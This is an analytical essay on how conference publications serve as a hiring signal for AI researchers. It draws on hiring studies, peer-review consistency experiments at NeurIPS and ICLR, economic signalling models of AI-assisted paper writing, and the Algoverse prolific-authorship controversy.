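*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence that companies respond to papers. It matches about 150,000 people who wrote computer science papers with the job histories on their online professional profiles, and tracks moves to six large firms: Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhDs working at one of the six rose from 5% to 11%, while the share still in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%.

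Each extra AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of working at one of these firms, an increase of about 7% relative to the average chance. This doesn't show that the papers caused the hiring, because people who want industry jobs may write more AI papers, and able people may both publish more and interview better.

To better isolate the effect of acceptance, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from ICLR, which publishes its rejected submissions and reviews. They compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted there between 2017 and 2020, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in review scores, demographics and job history. Papers with similar scores can easily get different decisions, so acceptance was partly luck for authors near the borderline.

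Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Without the reweighting, the estimate was 2.4 points over three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, whose chance of joining one of ICLR's corporate sponsors within three years also rose by 10 points. These are big differences for a decision about one paper, given that only about one in nine new PhDs was joining these firms.

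If the comparison is fair, researchers whose papers narrowly got in were no better than those whose papers narrowly missed. The firms were therefore responding partly to the acceptance itself. Visibility could be part of the reason, since accepted authors present at the conference, where sponsors recruit. The estimate probably understates how much a publication helps, because many of the rejected authors will have published the same work elsewhere a few months later.

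Acceptance made male students more likely to join one of the six firms but no more likely to get a tenure-track job. The reverse was true for female students. The difference could come from what the students wanted or from how employers treated them.

The six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the data include all jobs, not only research posts. ICLR was much smaller when these authors submitted, so an acceptance in 2026 may count for less.

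Less is known about whether papers raise pay. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census earnings records. By 2021, the top 1% of earnings in industry had reached $1.94 million a year in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 in academia. The earnings of people who left academia permanently rose by 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within it. But the top 1% are ranked by pay rather than by number of papers, so the figures don't show what another paper is worth to someone already in industry.

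Neither study can say much about people whom labs hired without any papers, because someone has to publish before they appear in the data.

### Counting talent by conference papers

Researchers who compare countries or companies by their AI talent have far more people to assess than a hiring committee does, and they too often rely on publications. In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* treated researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 as the world's elite AI researchers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang counted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors and used AI tools to trace the backgrounds of more than 10,000 of those authors. They found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, an earlier version of the project with a much smaller sample found 27% working in China and 46% in the United States.

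The method is easy to repeat and applies the same standard to every country, but papers average more than four authors, so the "elite" includes many people who played a small part in one project. It also leaves out anyone who published only at other conferences that year or worked on something their employer kept private. Google was the top institution in 2022, and Peking University had replaced it by 2025. A company would fall in this ranking whether its best people left or stayed and stopped publishing.

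Zeki Data, a British company, instead counts people by job. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). This should include staff who have never written a paper, but it will miss some who keep no public profile, and a job title is weak evidence of how good someone is.

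A third method is to start with the people behind one lab's work and then look up their records. Johnston and Zegart (2026) did this for the Chinese company DeepSeek in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. They describe the 80 contributors who had ever had a US affiliation as the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations. This method at least starts with people who helped build something important, but the study still ranks them by citations, and a few heavily cited papers can raise an average a lot.

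### Why some labs hire people without papers

Anthropic reports on its current careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining. About half have PhDs, and some employees never went to college. The company asks applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their CV.

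Anthropic notes that all its papers have engineers among the authors, often as first author. Some of these people must have built their publication record after they were hired, so a lab having well-published staff doesn't necessarily mean that it hires well-published people.

Labs look beyond papers partly because much of their work is engineering. Someone on Anthropic's pre-training team might spend months getting a training run to work across thousands of chips, and a conference paper on a new algorithm is weak evidence that its author could do that. Growth is probably another reason. Nolan reports figures from Zeki showing that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. Few people have trained the most advanced models, and every lab wants them, so a company that doubles in size every year has to hire some people without that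 experience.

OpenAI's early-career programme replaces papers with competition results because, in the company's view, exceptional reasoning is "one of the strongest predictors of success" in this research. The advert contains no data to support that. Competition results are easy for a recruiter to compare and check, because everyone gets the same problems and the ranking is public. A 21-year-old can also have an outstanding result without a supervisor, a computing budget or the time to get a paper through review. But competition problems have known answers and can be solved in hours, so doing well at them doesn't show whether someone can pick a good question or know when to abandon a bad one.

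A residency avoids this problem by letting the lab watch people do research for six months. When OpenAI started its programme in 2022, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that many talented people wanted to contribute to AI but couldn't find an easy way in. The lab pays each resident $18,300 a month, or about $110,000 in total, plus equity, and senior researchers also give their time. A residency costs far more than reading a CV, so the lab still needs a quick way to choose among applicants.

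### When labs keep their own work private

Working at an industry lab also leaves researchers with thinner publication records. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left academia permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, while the number of patents they obtained rose more than sixfold. By about 2019, 68% of the AI researchers in their data worked in industry, but industry produced only around 32% of AI papers.

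Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop. Five years after moving, researchers at the six big firms were publishing about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. The gap was smaller for AI papers, at 46%, and the movers' output of highly cited AI papers went up. Some researchers may have published unusually fast just before moving to get hired, which would exaggerate the drop.

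Most of this happened before companies openly tightened their rules. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, April 2025) covered a *Financial Times* story in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to Nolan's later account, the changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Work that might reveal a commercially valuable technique or a weakness in a product became especially hard to publish. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to contribute.

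If the six-month embargo also stops authors submitting to conferences, a paper that is ready in early May misses that month's NeurIPS deadline and ICLR's in September. By the time the authors can submit it, another group may have published the same idea.

Meta made a similar change later in 2025. Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reported that the company's research lab, FAIR, would have to put papers through additional review. Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly because of another appointment, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. A Meta spokesperson quoted in heise online's *FAIR* denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing.

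It is hard to say how much researchers mind the publication rules. In Zeki's data, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023 but about two in the third quarter of 2026, and Zeki's researchers suggest that the rules may have made the lab less attractive. But the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the chance of shares in companies about to go public. And 21% of those who left in the most recent year went to Meta, which had tightened its own rules, so they can't all have been looking for more freedom to publish.

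Industry's share of conference papers was falling well before 2025. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had declined by 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding fell after 2020 and was 9% in 2022. Conferences grew so fast in these years that companies could have published as many papers as before and still lost share. Coakley and colleagues also found that from 2018 onwards, industry papers described their data and methods more fully than academic ones. They suggest that the papers companies still publish may be those that no longer give them a competitive edge.

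The effect on an individual's record therefore depends heavily on their team. The listed duties of DeepMind's Information Quality post include publishing at top conferences, so whoever gets it should be able to keep adding to their record. A colleague who works on improving Gemini, Google's main AI model, may publish no papers and could then find it hard to meet the "strong publication record" requirement in DeepMind's advert.

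## How well does a paper count measure research ability?

Better researchers probably publish more on average, but a paper count is only a rough measure of research ability. Different reviewers might have rejected the same papers, some people submit far more often than others, and each paper counts in full for every coauthor. These problems would remain even if nobody padded their record or had an AI write papers.

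### Two committees judging the same papers

As program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale at NeurIPS 2021, without telling the reviewers that a second committee existed (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

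| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The first figure is lower because it also counts the papers both committees rejected, which were most of them. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers, and only one committee accepted another 203. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about 77% of each other's picks, so reviewers did much better than chance.

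The 2014 result is less certain because the sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the second committee would have kept between 38% and 62% of accepted papers. In 2021, some authors replied in detail only to the committee that had given them better scores, which may have affected the results.

Many disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the area chairs responsible for papers on which the committees disagreed, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. But for 24 papers, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other for rejection. In a related survey, even co-authors with several joint submissions disagreed around a third of the time about which was better.

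Spotlights and orals, the grades meant to mark the best papers, were no more reliable. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these grades and agreed on only three. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 choices, almost the same proportion as for accepted papers in general. A hiring committee that gives a lot of extra credit for a spotlight is relying on an especially noisy decision.

### Whether reviewing has become noisier

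Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026) calls these two experiments the only direct measurements of how often a new set of reviewers would change a decision. NeurIPS ran another reviewing experiment in 2026, but it tested AI assistance for reviewers and did not have two committees judge the same papers. More recent estimates come from models fitted to ICLR's public scores.

Huang used nine years of final scores, covering 36,113 papers, to estimate how much of the variation came from the papers and how much from the reviewers. In simulations, replacing the reviewers changed 20% to 25% of decisions, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. These figures may be too low, because for 2021 the model predicted 22% disagreement among papers that received a decision, compared with 26.6% in the real experiment once Huang left out withdrawn papers.

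*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) stud­ies the scores reviewers gave before discussion. Between ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2027, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. In the paper's simulations, running the conference again with new reviewers would have kept 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. Random selection would have kept 32%. The chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

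Careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the earlier part of this decline. Between 2023 and 2025, the spread of scores for any one paper hardly changed, but high scores became rarer and more papers scored near the borderline. The sharpest fall came in 2027, when ICLR moved to a four-level scale and the number of reviews per paper dropped from about four to about three. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of that year's fall to these two changes.

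The two studies can both be right, because discussion brings reviewers' scores closer together and Huang looked only at the scores after discussion. The 2021 experiment suggests that discussion doesn't make decisions much more accurate, since the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The estimates for 2027 are only simulations, and they define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers tend to agree on.

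Arbuzov and colleagues reject the idea that ICLR has become a lottery. In their 2027 simulation, the typical accepted paper was better than 75% of submissions, and the typical rejected paper was better than 38%. Reviewers could usually tell a very good paper from a very bad one but had trouble with the many in between.

### Comparing scores across research areas

A researcher's chances of acceptance also depend on their topic. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared acceptance rates for papers with the same average score. Among 2026 papers that scored around 5, the median gap in acceptance rates between two topics was about 6 percentage points.

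Some gaps were much larger. When Xu and colleagues pooled all six years, papers scoring around 5 had an average acceptance rate of 53% in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. But each topic had only about 80 papers at that score, so chance will have exaggerated the extremes. When all the topics were tested together, the difference was one that would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which is reasonable but not strong evidence that topic matters.

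This means a committee can't treat review scores from different fields as equivalent. It doesn't prove that ICLR treats some areas unfairly, because reviewers in one area may give lower scores for equally good work. In that case, area chairs would be right to accept papers there with lower scores.

Overall acceptance rates, which matter more for a paper count, varied from 18% to 46% between topics. In 2026, ten fast-growing topics, such as giving models more computing time to answer a question, averaged 32.5%, while ten established topics that were slow-growing or shrinking averaged 24.6%. The fast-growing topics may have attracted better work, but a student whose supervisor works on an unfashionable topic may also end up with fewer papers than an equally able student working on a popular one.

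### Review scores and later citations

Citations offer a way to check reviewers' judgment against what other researchers later found useful. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of its 414 accepted papers. The correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers online, and among those the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

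Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. That may be too harsh, because reviewers have already filtered out the low-scoring papers. The accepted papers therefore have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation with those scores look weaker.

Later studies report very different correlations. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), the correlation among accepted papers was about 0.15 at ICLR and 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports much higher figures for ICLR, 0.57 overall and 0.43 among accepted papers. It isn't clear why the results differ, but even a correlation of 0.43 would leave most of the variation in citations unexplained.

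Citations partly reflect fashion, so they may undervalue work that takes the field in a new direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used citation patterns to estimate how disruptive each paper was, meaning how far it redirected later research. On average, 8,586 accepted ICLR papers were no more disruptive than 13,716 rejected ones. Disruptiveness is hard to measure, but this result gives little reason to think acceptance identifies people with unusually original ideas.

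### What an empty record shows

An example with invented odds shows how review noise affects judgments about a researcher. Suppose a strong researcher's papers each have a 35% chance of acceptance and an ordinary researcher's each have a 25% chance, which is close to the main conferences' recent acceptance rates. Suppose also that the result for one paper doesn't affect the odds for the next.

After four submissions, the chance that the strong researcher has no accepted papers is 0.65⁴, or 18%. For the ordinary researcher, it is 0.75⁴, or 32%. If a committee initially thought a candidate was equally likely to be strong or ordinary, an empty record should lower its estimate that the candidate is strong from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32), or 36%.

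| Papers accepted out of four | Chance for a strong researcher | Chance for an ordinary researcher | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| 1 | 38% | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 31% | 21% | 60% |
| 3 | 11% | 5% | 70% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 79% |

A committee that rejects everyone with no accepted papers will lose many strong candidates. Having one paper accepted out of four barely changes the odds that a candidate is strong.

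These results depend on how far apart the two researchers are. If the strong researcher's odds were 50% instead of 35%, an empty record would lower the estimate to about 16%. Four rejections in a row would be very surprising for someone whose papers were nearly always among the best submitted. But the gap of ten percentage points in this example is not unreasonably small. It is slightly larger than the gap Xu and colleagues found between fast-growing and established topics, so the choice of topic could matter about as much as the difference in ability.

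Luck takes many submissions to average out. After 20 submissions each, the strong researcher would expect seven acceptances and the ordinary one five, but the ordinary one would have at least as many about 30% of the time. Most people applying for a PhD or a first job have submitted far fewer than 20 papers. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against judging researchers by their number of papers at top venues, especially early in a career.

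Committees also can't see how many papers a candidate submitted. If the ordinary researcher submits eight papers and the strong one submits four, they can expect 2.0 and 1.4 acceptances. The ordinary researcher will have more papers accepted about 52% of the time, fewer about 24% of the time, and the same number otherwise. If all strong researchers submitted four papers and all ordinary ones eight, an empty record would even be a good sign, because the strong researchers would be more likely to have nothing accepted.

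Submitting more often can reflect a real strength, such as working quickly, but it can also come from more time, more computing power, more collaborators or a lower standard for what is worth submitting. A committee could search ICLR's public rejections for failed attempts, but it would miss any NeurIPS rejections that the authors kept private.

Decisions about one person's papers are not fully independent. The papers often share a topic, a supervisor and a writing style, so whatever put off the reviewers of one may put off the reviewers of the next. Four rejections that share a cause are therefore weaker evidence of research ability than four unrelated ones.

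At these odds, the strong researcher would need an average of 2.9 attempts to get a paper accepted, and the ordinary one would need four. With a major deadline about every four months, the ordinary researcher would typically wait less than five months longer. If both resubmit each paper until it gets in, their counts will eventually depend mostly on how many papers they write. Resubmission protects good researchers from bad luck in the long run, but it doesn't help a student whose paper is still under review when applications are due.

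### Sharing a paper among more authors

Paper counts can also grow without anyone doing more research. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) gives a formula for this. If N researchers write P different papers with an average of k authors each, their CVs contain P × k entries in total, because each paper appears once per author. The average CV therefore lists (P × k) / N papers.

If 100 researchers write 60 papers with three authors each, their CVs contain 180 entries, or 1.8 per person. If the same 60 papers have five authors each, the CVs contain 300 entries, or 3 per person. The average record looks much better, but the group has still produced only 0.6 papers per researcher.

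Leibel tested whether this explains why young researchers now have longer records. The study covers researchers at Western institutions in five broad fields, with 90,735 people in the main analysis and more than 200,000 in the largest version. Leibel counted the papers each person published in the first ten years of their career, then divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the most to the first author and the second most to the last. On a five-author paper, the first author would get about 46% of the credit, the last author would get 26%, and the three in the middle would share just under 30%.

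The table compares people who started publishing in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

| Field | Papers per person | Authors per paper | Output after dividing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental sciences | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

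In every field, people's records grew considerably while their share of the work behind those records stayed about the same or fell. Even the increase in chemistry disappeared when Leibel analyzed the data in other reasonable ways.

Computer science is not one of the five fields, so these percentages may not apply to machine learning, but the formula does because it is arithmetic. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) gives an average of 5.0 authors per paper at ICLR and about 4.5 at NeurIPS and ICML, with all years combined. At 4.5 authors each, the roughly 19,600 main-track papers from these conferences in 2026 would create about 88,000 CV entries. Someone would have to repeat Leibel's analysis on machine learning researchers to find out whether larger teams explain longer records in the field.

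Committees can partly correct for shared credit by looking at author position. Under Leibel's system, ten middle authorships on five-author papers are worth about the same as two first authorships, although a simple count would score them five times as high. But no formula can recover what each person did, and dividing credit too strictly would discourage people from helping on projects that need a large team.

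### Whether early papers predict later work

A noisy paper count could still be useful to an employer if people with more early papers went on to do better research. To test this properly, a study would have to record the early papers of everyone who started out in research and follow all of those people, including the ones who left. Studies that follow only people who stayed can give a misleading answer.

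Suppose that 100 people finish a PhD, half with many papers and half with few. Employers prefer the first group and hire 30 of them for research jobs, compared with 10 from the second. Everyone hired then publishes three papers a year, and the rest publish none. A study of the 40 people with jobs would find that early papers made no difference to later output, while a study of all 100 would find that the first group published three times as much per person (1.8 papers a year compared with 0.6). This gap could exist entirely because employers gave the first group more of the jobs.

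The comparison among people with jobs is also skewed because someone hired with few papers probably had another strength, such as one exceptional idea or a very enthusiastic reference. Their later success wouldn't show that a typical person with few papers would have done equally well. Leibel's main analysis includes only people who kept publishing for at least ten years. That makes sense for studying publication trends, but it would be a bad sample for testing whether early papers predict success, because it leaves out almost everyone who gave up or moved on.

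Later papers are also a poor measure of success in machine learning, because many researchers move to companies and then publish far less. A study that measured success by papers would count many of these researchers as failures, including some doing the most advanced work in the field.

If success is measured by total papers or citations, a researcher's ten-year total includes the papers from the first three years, so the early and later figures will be correlated even if the early papers don't predict anything about the next seven. A fair test would count only papers from the last seven years. It would also need to account for people who stay with the same productive supervisor or collaborators, since their output could continue because of the group.

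A promising approach is to extend Miserocchi and colleagues' comparison of ICLR authors whose papers received similar scores but different decisions. Their study looked at which jobs these people got, but experts could also judge the quality of their later work without seeing their publication records. If the two groups started out equally able, any later difference would be an effect of acceptance on their careers, and a hiring committee shouldn't mistake it for a difference in talent. A fellowship can run a simpler test by comparing its selection scores with how well its fellows do, although it too has results only for the people it admitted.

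### What a count does measure

A first-author paper at a top venue is good evidence that someone can finish a research project. The author usually had to get a result, explain it clearly enough for strangers to follow, answer reviewers' criticisms and perhaps revise the paper after a rejection. Many people who discuss research well never do this, so an employer can learn a lot from the first paper of someone with no other record.

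An accepted paper is likely to be reasonably good. In Arbuzov and colleagues' 2027 simulation, 78% of accepted papers came from the better half of submissions. Several first-author papers are stronger evidence than one, because reviewers are unlikely to have been too generous every time.

A paper count partly measures skill at writing papers. In the 2014 data, the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was how confident reviewers were in their reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also more likely to be cited. Clear writing is valuable in most research jobs, but it doesn't show that a person works on important questions.

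A paper count is least useful for judging research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and to know when to drop a project. A researcher who realizes after a month that an idea won't work has nothing to list, while someone who spends a year turning the same idea into a passable paper may get it into NeurIPS.

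## What happens to the signal when papers become cheap to produce?

Publication counts can still be a useful hiring signal when papers become easier to produce, as long as weaker researchers find them harder to produce than stronger ones do. Employers can then ask for more papers. If new tools make papers equally easy for both groups to produce, employers won't be able to tell them apart by publication count, however many papers they require.

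### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work in 1973. Suppose an employer can't tell strong researchers from ordinary ones, so it hires anyone with at least *n* papers. The rule separates the two groups if writing *n* papers is worth the cost to a strong researcher but not to an ordinary one:

*n* × (strong researcher's cost per paper) < value of the job < *n* × (ordinary researcher's cost per paper)

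Suppose the job is worth 100 units of time and effort to both a strong researcher and an ordinary one, and a paper takes the strong researcher 20 units and the ordinary one 40. If the employer asks for two papers, the ordinary researcher needs 80 units to write them, so both will apply. If it asks for three, the ordinary researcher would need 120 units, which is more than the job is worth, and gives up. The strong researcher needs 60 and comes out 40 ahead.

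Now suppose AI tools cut the effort per paper to 10 units for the strong researcher and 15 for the ordinary one. Three papers take the ordinary researcher only 45 units, so an employer that keeps its old rule will hire everyone. Six would take only 90, so the employer has to require at least seven to tell the two apart. Seven papers would take the ordinary researcher 105 units and the strong one 70. The strong researcher now writes more than twice as many papers and comes out only 30 ahead, although each paper takes half the effort it used to.

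| Cost per paper (strong, ordinary) | Lowest number that separates them | Total cost to the strong researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 | 3 | 60 |
| 10, 20 | 6 | 60 |
| 10, 15 | 7 | 70 |
| 10, 10 | none | – |

Whether the rule works depends on the ratio between the two costs. If tools halve both, the employer has to double its requirement, but the strong researcher is no worse off. If the costs become equal, each researcher will meet any requirement the other is willing to meet. The rule can fail a little earlier because papers come in whole numbers. At costs of 15 and 16, the employer would have to require between 6.25 and 6.67 papers.

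In practice, reviewers' decisions depend partly on luck, so some strong researchers will fall short of any publication threshold. Employers also don't know how much effort a paper took each candidate. And a student who started a PhD when three papers were enough may finish it when employers want seven.

### Adding an interview

Employers also interview applicants, which could help if papers stop being informative. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models a recruiter who sees whether an applicant has many papers or few, and whether the applicant passed a test of understanding, such as an interview.

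In their model, applicants have high, medium or low potential. Before applying, those with high or medium potential either study their field deeply or study it shallowly and use AI to write papers. Deep study takes more effort, especially for people with medium potential, but it always produces understanding, which shallow study never does. High-potential applicants end up with many papers either way, while medium-potential applicants do so only if they use AI. Low-potential applicants make no choice and have neither papers nor understanding.

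Applicants who understand their field always pass the interview. The others usually fail but sometimes pass by luck. The recruiter gains *A* from hiring someone with many papers and *B* from hiring someone who understands the field, or *A* + *B* if both are true. The recruiter gains *r* from rejecting an applicant.

If *A* is at least as large as *r*, having many papers is enough to justify hiring an applicant. Applicants then have no reason to study deeply, and the recruiter hires even people who fail the interview, no matter how accurate it is. No other outcome is stable in this case.

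If *A* is smaller than *r*, the recruiter hires only people it believes understand the field. Four patterns can then be stable, meaning neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. The table uses Pal and Park's example, in which 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and the interview catches 90% of those who lack understanding.

| Who studies deeply | Whom the recruiter hires | Share of hires who understand the field |
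|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | – |
| High potential only | People with many papers who pass | 86% |
| High and medium potential | Anyone who passes | 98% |
| Medium potential only | People with few papers who pass | 96% |

Of every 100 applicants, 30 have high potential, study deeply and pass. Another 50 have medium potential and use AI, and 5 of them pass by luck. The recruiter can't tell these groups apart, so 30 of the 35 hires, or 86%, understand the field.

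When no applicants study, recruiters know that anyone who passes the interview was lucky, so they ignore the result and hire nobody. Applicants then see no reward for studying. This pattern can persist however much recruiters value understanding. A department that started trusting its interviews would at first hire only lucky people, so Pal and Park argue that departments would need to commit to the change together.

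In the last pattern, a long publication record counts against an applicant. Recruiters assume that anyone with many papers used AI, so they hire only people with few papers. A high-potential applicant who studies deeply still produces many papers, so recruiters suspect them too.

Pal and Park also consider what happens if AI lets high-potential applicants write even more, producing records worth 2*A*. These applicants then stop studying deeply once *A* reaches half of *r*, because their papers alone will get them hired. In simulations where applicants and recruiters copied whoever was doing better, deep study became less common than in the basic model, and it disappeared when the interview caught only half of the applicants who lacked understanding. High-potential applicants studied more when recruiters committed in advance to rejecting enormous records.

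This result depends heavily on several assumptions. In the model, nobody learns anything from using AI, which Pal and Park acknowledge is a simplification, and no knowledgeable applicant has a bad interview. AI also gives medium-potential applicants many papers but does nothing for low-potential ones, which is odd. If low-potential applicants could use it too, two more people would pass by luck in the example above, and the share of hires who understand the field would fall from 86% to 81%. A department with a vacancy usually hires somebody, so a market with no hiring is unlikely to last.

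The more believable result is that a better interview changes little if the employer hires people with long records anyway.

### Research assistants and their letters

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) looks at an earlier career stage, the two years or so that many people in economics spend as a professor's research assistant before applying for a PhD. They accept low pay in the hope of a strong recommendation letter.

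In Wang's model, professors choose how many assistants to hire and how much to invest in AI. Each assistant has high or low ability and chooses whether to work hard. The professor then writes each assistant a good or bad recommendation letter, and admissions committees fill a fixed number of places. Professors may be tempted to write flattering letters for weak assistants, but those who do it too often lose their reputation for honesty.

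A good recommendation letter identifies able assistants if hard work is worthwhile for them but not for others. This is Spence's condition, applied to effort instead of papers. Suppose hard work improves an assistant's prospects by 50 and requires effort that, on the same scale, amounts to 30 for an able assistant and 70 for a less able one. Only the able assistant works hard. If AI reduces the effort to 25 and 45, both work hard, and their output no longer distinguishes them. Wang calls this the levelling effect of AI. AI can also help able people more than others, which would make the signal clearer, so the overall result depends on which effect is stronger.

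Even if AI helps everyone equally, it may not improve anyone's chances. If 200 applicants with good letters compete for 100 places, each has a 50% chance. If AI doubles the number of good letters, each applicant's chance falls to 25%. Wang concludes that competition can use up much of the benefit of higher productivity.

Wang also describes "effort laundering", in which an assistant can have AI produce clean code or a polished literature review and pass it off as careful work. As AI gets better at these routine tasks, a less able assistant who makes little effort becomes as likely to hand in excellent work as an able one who tries hard. A professor who wants to write credible letters then has to ignore routine work and judge assistants on new ideas.

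This solution depends on AI being unable to come up with the ideas itself. Wang assumes that novel tasks always need a human, but less than a year later Pal and Park pointed to AI models making progress on long-standing problems in several areas of mathematics. Professors may therefore have to watch how assistants work and question them about it. Wang suggests whiteboard explanations, live coding and records of how a project developed.

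Neither Wang nor Pal and Park test their models on hiring data. The models are useful for identifying which facts matter, above all whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak researchers.

The effect also depends on how many papers venues can accept. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated business-school journals that can publish only a limited number of papers. In the simulation, academics who adopted AI early did well at first, but acceptance rates then fell sharply as submissions grew. Machine learning conferences have so far accepted more papers as submissions grew, so making papers easier to produce is more likely to lengthen researchers' publication records than to leave them with nothing accepted.

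### Bad methods without bad intentions

Standards can fall even if nobody plans their career this carefully. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated laboratories that test hypotheses and publish positive results. More careful laboratories make fewer false discoveries but complete fewer studies. The laboratories that publish most produce the most successors, which inherit their methods.

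Over many generations of the simulation, effort falls to its minimum and false discoveries become common. Careless laboratories publish more and so leave more descendants, which drives the decline without anyone cheating or noticing it. Having laboratories repeat each other's studies doesn't stop the decline, even with heavy penalties for results that fail to replicate.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an independent attempt to reproduce the simulation. The results differed in one respect because of a coding error in the original, but led to the same conclusions. The replication confirms that the model behaves as described, but doesn't show that real laboratories behave the same way.

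*The natural selection of good science* poses the main challenge to the model. It lets laboratories spend effort on theory before running experiments, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In this version, laboratories return to high effort and false discoveries fall to the lowest level the methods allow, even without replication.

A laboratory with good hypotheses can publish many papers without being careless, because more of its discoveries will be correct. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones. If 10 are true, it makes 8 correct discoveries and 18 false ones. If 50 are true, it makes 40 correct discoveries and 10 false ones.

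Both models predate today's AI tools, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. A tool that speeds up writing but not checking should favour careless laboratories even more, but one that also makes proofs and code easier to check could have the opposite effect.

### Algoverse and the 113 papers

In December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Kevin Zhu, a recent computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, said he had published 113 AI papers that year. According to the report, which Landymore summarizes in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, 89 of the papers were due to be presented at NeurIPS. Many of Zhu's co-authors were students of his company, Algoverse, which charges $3,325 for a 12-week online course during which students are expected to submit work to AI conferences.

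Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer science professor, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to all of them. Zhu neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written any of them. He told the newspaper that his teams used ordinary productivity tools and sometimes language models for copy-editing or clarity.

Zhu later replied at greater length online, saying that the fees pay for mentoring and computing, and that many students, including those at schools without AI labs, have no other route into research. Algoverse offers scholarships and runs a separate, free AI safety fellowship. Zhu called the *Guardian*'s account misleading, partly because, he said, Algoverse's papers were a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions and had to meet the same standard as everyone else's.

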